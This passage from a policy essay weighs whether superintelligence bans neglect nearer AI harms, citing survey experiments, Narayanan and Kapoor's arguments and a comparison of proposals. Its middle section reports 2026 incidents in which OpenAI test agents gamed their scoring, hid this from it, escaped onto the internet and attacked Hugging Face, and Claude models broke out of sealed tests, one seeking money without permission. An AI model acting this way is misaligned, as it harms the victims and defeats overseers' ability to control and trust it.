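The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,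 and some read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various harms.

Even without prompting, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The table shows how the items about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
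| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

These significance levels are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the 0.42-point fall fits the idea of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

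This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that frightening headlines make readers care less about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured reactions to five short items, not to years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a minister with room for one AI bill has to choose. The results are therefore weak evidence about legislators, editors or research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

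The campaigns also address dangers that come sooner. Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement mentions economic displacement first and extinction last, and Bernie Sanders has sponsored one bill about data centres and jobs and another about superintelligence. Worries about the present and the future can evidently support each other. But they can also compete for lawmakers' time, since Sanders could have spent the time he devoted to superintelligence on a bill about discrimination.

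### When the remedies conflict

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue, more fundamentally, that protecting against superintelligence could make ordinary dangers worse (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they think inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more than a machine takeover. These dangers come from people using AI for their own ends,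 so the remedy is to prevent anyone from gaining too much power over it. Defending against superintelligence seems to require the opposite, which is to let a few authorities control the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would reduce competition, that a flaw in one widely used model could expose every product built on it, and that only researchers at a few companies would have the access they need to study safety. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Many of their suggestions, such as protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and building early warning systems, should help whether or not superintelligence is coming. But they admit that one group of measures, which includes releasing open models, could make a superintelligence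 harder to control.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this argument to hackers and terrorists. It says restrictions would buy little time, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments should use that time, it argues, to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The essay concedes that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. As Jotwell points out, the scepticism about precautionary bans in *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

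Unlike nonproliferation, which reserves superintelligence for a few, a worldwide halt forbids everyone to build it. The objection is stronger against exceptions to the halt. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep selling models already trained above the compute limit, but no newcomer could train another that large. This would protect today's leading companies from new rivals, though better methods might eventually let smaller models compete.

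AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on the latter.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' ability to break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on all their tasks, then spent five days trying to keep the scoring system from noticing. They got out of OpenAI's systems and onto the internet. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find information that would help, and took full control of one of its servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased internal research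 model was mainly responsible.

About 1,200 agents took part in the wider episode. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that they passed their work on to two later generations of agents, which operated unnoticed for weeks. But the agents did not copy themselves to other computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that their weights kept running on OpenAI's machines, so in principle the company could still switch them off.

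Anthropic then disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into three organisations since April, also from test environments meant to be sealed. One model tried to access money without permission. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says the damage in these cases appears to have been limited. Meta has also acknowledged an escape, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

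People who fear a loss of control see these incidents as a warning. Nate Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony". One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Sanders and Casar cited the incidents as a reason for their bill.

Others think the reaction is exaggerated. A column in TechCentral.ie mocks those who treated a break-in at one website as the beginning of the end of the world. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, which has an interest in how its customers think about such risks, blames poor management. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects dismissive replies from social media, where some users called the attack a marketing stunt and others said software cannot have intentions. Its author, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works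 at Anthropic, replies that a company with intruders in its servers won't much care whether they are sentient. He adds that OpenAI can be responsible for its agents and still not fully control them. That answers part of the complaint by Gebru and her co-authors, since calling the agents rogue need not excuse the company that left them running.

A third reading is that the attack was serious but does not justify a ban. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that disabled about a tenth of the internet. That accident led to the first computer emergency response team, which helped people prepare for deliberate attacks. The article argues that society should learn from such accidents and improve its response instead of prohibiting whole categories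 of experiment. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems inevitably fail. The article acknowledges that Perrow drew a different lesson, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

The incidents fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system would have to behave reliably in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones, and that a badly behaved one would soon be shut down. During a test, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and the company didn't notice for nearly two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that extraordinary intervention burdens companies for harm done by others. This objection is weaker here because the company's own agents did the harm. But people contained the attack and then strengthened their defences, much as advocates of resilience would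 hope.

The incidents also give some support to the objection that a ban on superintelligence neglects earlier dangers. A model well short of superintelligence escaped its developer's control, so the danger from early transformative AI is probably larger than many people assumed. In the earlier example with two stages of risk, a halt just before superintelligence would not reduce this danger. But the same failure also makes it less likely that developers could control a superintelligence, so it is a reason to raise the risk estimates for both stages.

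### Would the proposals have helped?

A ban on superintelligence alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The pause in the American bill might have, if it had begun before OpenAI trained the model, and so might the MIRI agreement. The British bill would not have applied to work done in California. Amodei's plan addresses the incident most directly. It covers the internal use of models as well as their release, and it would put outside evaluators in each company, though they might still have missed what OpenAI's own staff missed.

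The table extends this comparison to other dangers. The assessments are rough and assume that governments enforce each proposal.

| Nearer danger | 2025 statement | US bill | UK bill | MIRI agreement | Pacing (Amodei's plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals, terrorists or states | Does nothing: current models stay legal | Helps: officials supervise the removal of dangerous abilities | Mixed: stops companies training better hacking agents, even for defence | Helps: no larger general models, but old ones remain | Helps: testers check for biological and cyber dangers |
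| Rogue agents | Does nothing about systems short of superintelligence | Helps: officials monitor frontier systems at every stage | Helps, but only in Britain: the Home Secretary can order a developer to stop | Helps: slows the arrival of more capable agents, but existing ones keep running | Helps: companies assess risks before internal use |
| Unemployment | Does little now, but prevents the most complete replacement of workers | Helps a little: delays more capable models | Does little: most workplace AI stays legal | Helps: slows automation for as long as it lasts, though firms keep adopting old models | Helps a little: delays automation by months |
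| Concentration of power | Mixed: no company may build a superintelligence, but today's leaders keep their position | Mixed: charters restrain companies but may favour large ones | Mixed: restrains companies but gives the Home Secretary wide powers | Could make it worse: two governments gain control, and old models face fewer rivals | Mixed: outsiders see more, but large companies may shape the rules |
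| Present discrimination | Does nothing | Does almost nothing: the rules concern dangerous abilities | Does nothing: a biased hiring tool does not threaten the state | Does nothing: existing tools stay in use | Does nothing: it covers only frontier companies |

The last row supports the complaint that these proposals neglect dangers that come sooner. A landlord or an employer can discriminate with a small model that is years old, and no limit on frontier training will prevent that. This is a reason to pass other laws as well, but not a reason to reject a ban, unless governments would treat one AI law as enough.

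The first two rows are more favourable to the proposals, but mostly because of the proposals' rules on current frontier development. The 2025 statement has no such rules and leaves nearer dangers to other laws, so it does the least about them.

### If development stops but use continues

Supporters of a halt reply that stopping the development of more capable models would also limit several of the nearer dangers. Without new generations of AI, it would take longer for criminals to get better tools and for agents to become harder to control, and workers would have more time to adapt. This is a good reply for a halt that begins now, but a weak one for a halt that begins just before superintelligence, because most of these dangers would already have grown by then.

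One objection is that a halt would leave existing models in use. People could keep finding new uses for them, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Dean Ball, a critic of the 2025 statement who has since become OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, worries most about criminals who deliberately deploy swarms like the one in July. If current models can already form such swarms, a halt would come too late to stop criminals from deploying them and could only slow the swarms' improvement.

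Even that could be valuable, because defenders need time. The emergency response team set up after the Morris worm began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network took until about 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation uses this history to argue for better institutions and warns that there won't be two decades this time. The same history also supports slowing down, since governments could build those institutions during a halt.

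But a halt would keep better AI from defenders as well. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards made the leading American models unusable for this. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had demanded those safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that tools that find weaknesses in software have usually helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders can examine their own systems more closely. That may hold for a large software company, but a school or hospital can take months to install a fix. A halt is more useful if better AI would mainly help attackers, and could do harm if it would mainly help defenders.

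The danger that a few people will seize power depends even more on when a halt begins. Anyone trying to overthrow a government has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI agents that could do these people's work might remove this obstacle even if they weren't superintelligent. The MIRI agreement would try to stop development before that point, but a ban on superintelligence alone might allow such agents. Under any of the proposals in the table, a government could still use today's models for surveillance.
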